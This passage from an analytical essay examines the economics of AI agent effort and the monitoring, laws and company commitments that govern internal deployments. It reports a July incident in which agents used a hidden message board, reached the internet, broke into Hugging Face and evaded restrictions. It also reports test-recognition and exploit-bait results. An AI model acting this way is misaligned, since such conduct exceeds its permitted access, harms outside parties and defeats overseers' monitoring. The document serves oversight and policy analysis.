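Inside an AI company, a large project also has to compete with other projects for chips. If the company gives up its least valuable work first, the first chips a project takes cost little and the later ones displace more important work. Suppose the cost of one more token rises in proportion to the number already used, so that c = γn, where γ is a constant. On the logarithmic returns curve, the stopping rule becomes V·b/n = γn, which gives

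n = √(bV/γ)

At this rising price, a task worth 100,000 times as much justifies only about 316 times the effort, compared with 100,000 times at a fixed price. Competition for chips therefore limits a single run once it is large enough to displace important work. It would barely affect a project using 1% of the chips.

Executives can remove this limit quickly by deciding that one project matters more than the rest. Mowshowitz quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. A company that can move chips to monitoring in a few weeks could presumably move them to one very large search just as fast.

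Experiments that take calendar time are harder to speed up. If each try in the earlier ten-step plan needs a day-long experiment and has a one-in-ten chance of success, an agent making one try at a time needs about 100 days. If it makes 44 tries at once, it has a 99% chance of getting a step right on the first day, so the whole plan usually takes ten days. The deployer pays for about 440 experiments instead of 100 and saves about 90 days, but can't shorten the plan to less than ten days by spending more.

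This limits how fast one run can make progress, but the run can still use an enormous amount of computation if the deployer is willing to wait. The limit hardly applies to some of the most expensive searches, because a computer can check a proof without laboratory work and a test run in the NanoGPT speedrun takes under two minutes. It matters more for medicine and for AI research that requires training large models.

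The last shortage is of people's attention. Over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks needed a person to step in. If each intervention takes 20 minutes and a researcher can spare four hours a day, the researcher can handle 12 interventions a day, and starting more agents mostly produces a queue. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

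Limited attention restricts how many runs a team can keep on track, but not how much effort goes into each one, because an unsupervised agent can keep using tokens. Many of the agents in the July incident worked for days without anyone directing them. A lack of attention may therefore reduce what a company gets for its money without reducing the risk.

### Whether a few large deployments are easier to watch

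The concentration of most of the effort in a few deployments could be reassuring, because few organizations can run agents on such a scale, and they employ many of the people who understand the models best. An AI company can also read its agents' reasoning and inspect the activity inside its models, which an outside customer usually can't do.

Monitoring the largest runs would also take fairly little computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computation needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference computation being monitored. On the lognormal curve fitted to Vantage's data, the top 1% of deployments use 40% of all tokens, so monitoring only those would add about 8% to total computation. If harm grows with effort to the power of 1.5, those deployments account for 78% of the expected harm.

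The July incident shows how this can fail at a company with the expertise and the tools. OpenAI protects its customers with standing instructions, an automatic reviewer that can block an agent's actions, and classifiers that look for dangerous behavior. None of these covered the tests where the incident happened. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal programming agents and many of its training runs, but not these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

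People at OpenAI had also seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and that agents had reached the internet. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4, the agents' activity crashed a server that supplied software packages. The security team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. The people leading that response didn't know how important the messages were. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to the agents four days later.

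So the expertise existed, but the people who needed the information didn't have it. Such a gap can be worse when one company runs many of the world's largest deployments on the same infrastructure, because one unmonitored system can expose a large share of them at once. The people who decide how much monitoring is enough may also be under pressure to finish the work that the monitoring interrupts.

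The reassuring view has even less support when applied to governments. Outsiders have no way to find out how closely an intelligence agency monitors the agents it runs in secret, or whether it monitors them at all. Legislators who oversee classified programs could ask, but they depend on the agency for answers.

### Laws and commitments on internal use

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. They had examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. They recommended that each company decide in advance who may use an advanced model internally and under what conditions, and set up a board to oversee those decisions.

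California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

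SB 53 comes closest to mentioning effort when it requires a developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but it does not define "extensively". Its threshold for computing power counts training, including later fine-tuning, but not the computation a finished model uses on a task. A developer could therefore comply while letting an agent work on one problem without limit.

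The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At list prices, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile for agent use in October would spend that much in 44 days. The law may work better through publicity and whistleblower protections than through fines. It does little to limit governments, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, and Meta declined. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter commit to assessing these models throughout the models' life cycle and to describing how they use them, including to develop other models.

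Unlike SB 53, the code refers several times to how much computation a model uses on tasks. It lists inference computation among the possible triggers for a new round of light testing. Companies testing a model for dangerous abilities are supposed to adjust the computation it can use so that they don't underestimate it, and to give the testers enough computing power for long runs. These provisions address the problem AISI found, that a test with a small budget misses what a model can do with a larger one. But they apply to testing and don't limit how much computation a company may let the model use for actual work.

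The code also may not cover models that a company never sells. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security, so it doesn't cover the government uses that are hardest to observe.

The newest commitment is the accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports protections against AI getting into systems it isn't supposed to reach, as happened in July. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating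 ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

The White House has since said that the companies will set minimum standards for AI oversight by January 31, 2027, and hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The terms reported so far cover who checks a company's controls. The standards could still address effort, for example by requiring closer supervision of the longest runs. They could also become mandatory, since the White House is considering binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

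A company could easily write a rule requiring a senior employee to approve any task that takes more than 1,000 times the median effort. On the σ = 2.07 curve, that would mean about 420 approvals per million tasks. Many company spending caps already work similarly. But effort is hard to count, because a team could split one project into many small tasks, and agents that share their findings can together exceed the threshold while each stays below it. The threshold would also have to fall as models improve. For example, OpenAI's Astra succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning software flaws into attacks, while writing far fewer tokens.

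### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's first response came without an order from a regulator, but only after its agents had broken into another company. The company temporarily stopped its strongest models from working in research clusters on jobs that could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI has described the cost and the delays to its research as great, so it was evidently willing to put off valuable work.

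OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It monitors every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough and expensive automatic investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

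The whole process can therefore take an hour, which is about how long OpenAI's persistent internal model needed to get around its restrictions and publish its speedrun entry. In an hour, 1,000 agents do 1,000 hours of work. OpenAI has since added faster controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. A 2026 article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, reports that training is now done offline, that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

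The 20% cost of monitoring does very little to reduce effort. If it raised the cost of each token by 20%, a deployer would use 17% fewer tokens on the logarithmic curve, and only about 180,000 fewer on the saturating curve with k at 1 million tokens. Monitoring helps if it catches misconduct, and the length of a run matters less if someone can reliably stop it when it goes wrong.

OpenAI has also said that companies should have to do more than the law requires. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Fortune (2026).

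### Where the restricted computing power went

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August provide rare evidence of what happens when a company limits one model. They cut the computing power for training Astra-class models by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. For every 100 chips used in this work before the restrictions, the number running Astra-class models fell from about 25 to about 10, while the number running other models rose from 75 to 87.

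The restriction was worthwhile if Astra-class models were the main danger. It cut total risk by about 42% if an hour of work on an Astra-class model carried ten times the risk of an hour on another model, but by only 2% if the hours were equally risky. A rule that covers one model can thus greatly reduce the danger from that model while hardly reducing the company's total effort.

OpenAI concluded more generally that computing power stays valuable and flexible under new controls and "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses." It suggested that debates about the pace of AI should also consider how to use the chips that a restriction frees. They could go to safety research, for example, but restricting one model doesn't ensure that.

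The evidence covers one company, one week and only some of its training work. Astra's use was already unusual before the restriction, because most of the computing power for its experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to testing new safety and security measures. OpenAI called the pattern consistent with substitution, and its researchers' accounts supported this, but some of the increase in other work might have happened anyway. A longer restriction could have different effects, because researchers might run out of useful work for the older models or build a new model that the restriction doesn't cover.

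### Price, rules and disposition

OpenAI is also trying to change what its agents do when they get stuck. In July, agents given impossible tasks rarely gave up. The company now trains models with graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. It rewards models for correctly recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also trains them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

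To test the result, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test from July, and added security weaknesses as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards that customers get, tried to exploit the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's decision to reject one of its actions.

These are large improvements, but they don't show that the rate is zero. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of tests, and even zero attempts in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate of about 3%. Models may also behave better because they recognize a test, and the July agents had thought a great deal about how OpenAI would score them.

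Price can work as a safeguard even when nobody notices a problem. It limits a programmer's forgotten agent as well as one that has started to cheat. But it limits useful and dangerous work alike, and it stops being a limit when a task is valuable enough to justify the expense. A rule can apply however much the task is worth, and can target the most dangerous models or kinds of access. However, it depends on someone detecting violations, and in July OpenAI's agents got around its rules and isolated environments for weeks.

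A model keeps its disposition even when its user is a rich customer or an agency that answers to no regulator, unless someone retrains it. But all copies of a model share the same disposition. If training has left a fault that appears only after very long runs, 10,000 agents running on that model can all have the fault at once, whereas 10,000 customers are unlikely to remove their spending caps on the same day.

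Deployers may also resist an agent that stops too readily. In the earlier example with $10 million at stake, it made sense to continue for billions of tokens even when the task was twice as likely to be impossible as merely hard. A company in that position would restart an agent that gave up, or train the next one to be more persistent. The company would have much less reason to object to an agent that keeps going using only permitted methods. Astra behaved more like this in the bait tests, where it ignored the shortcuts and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.
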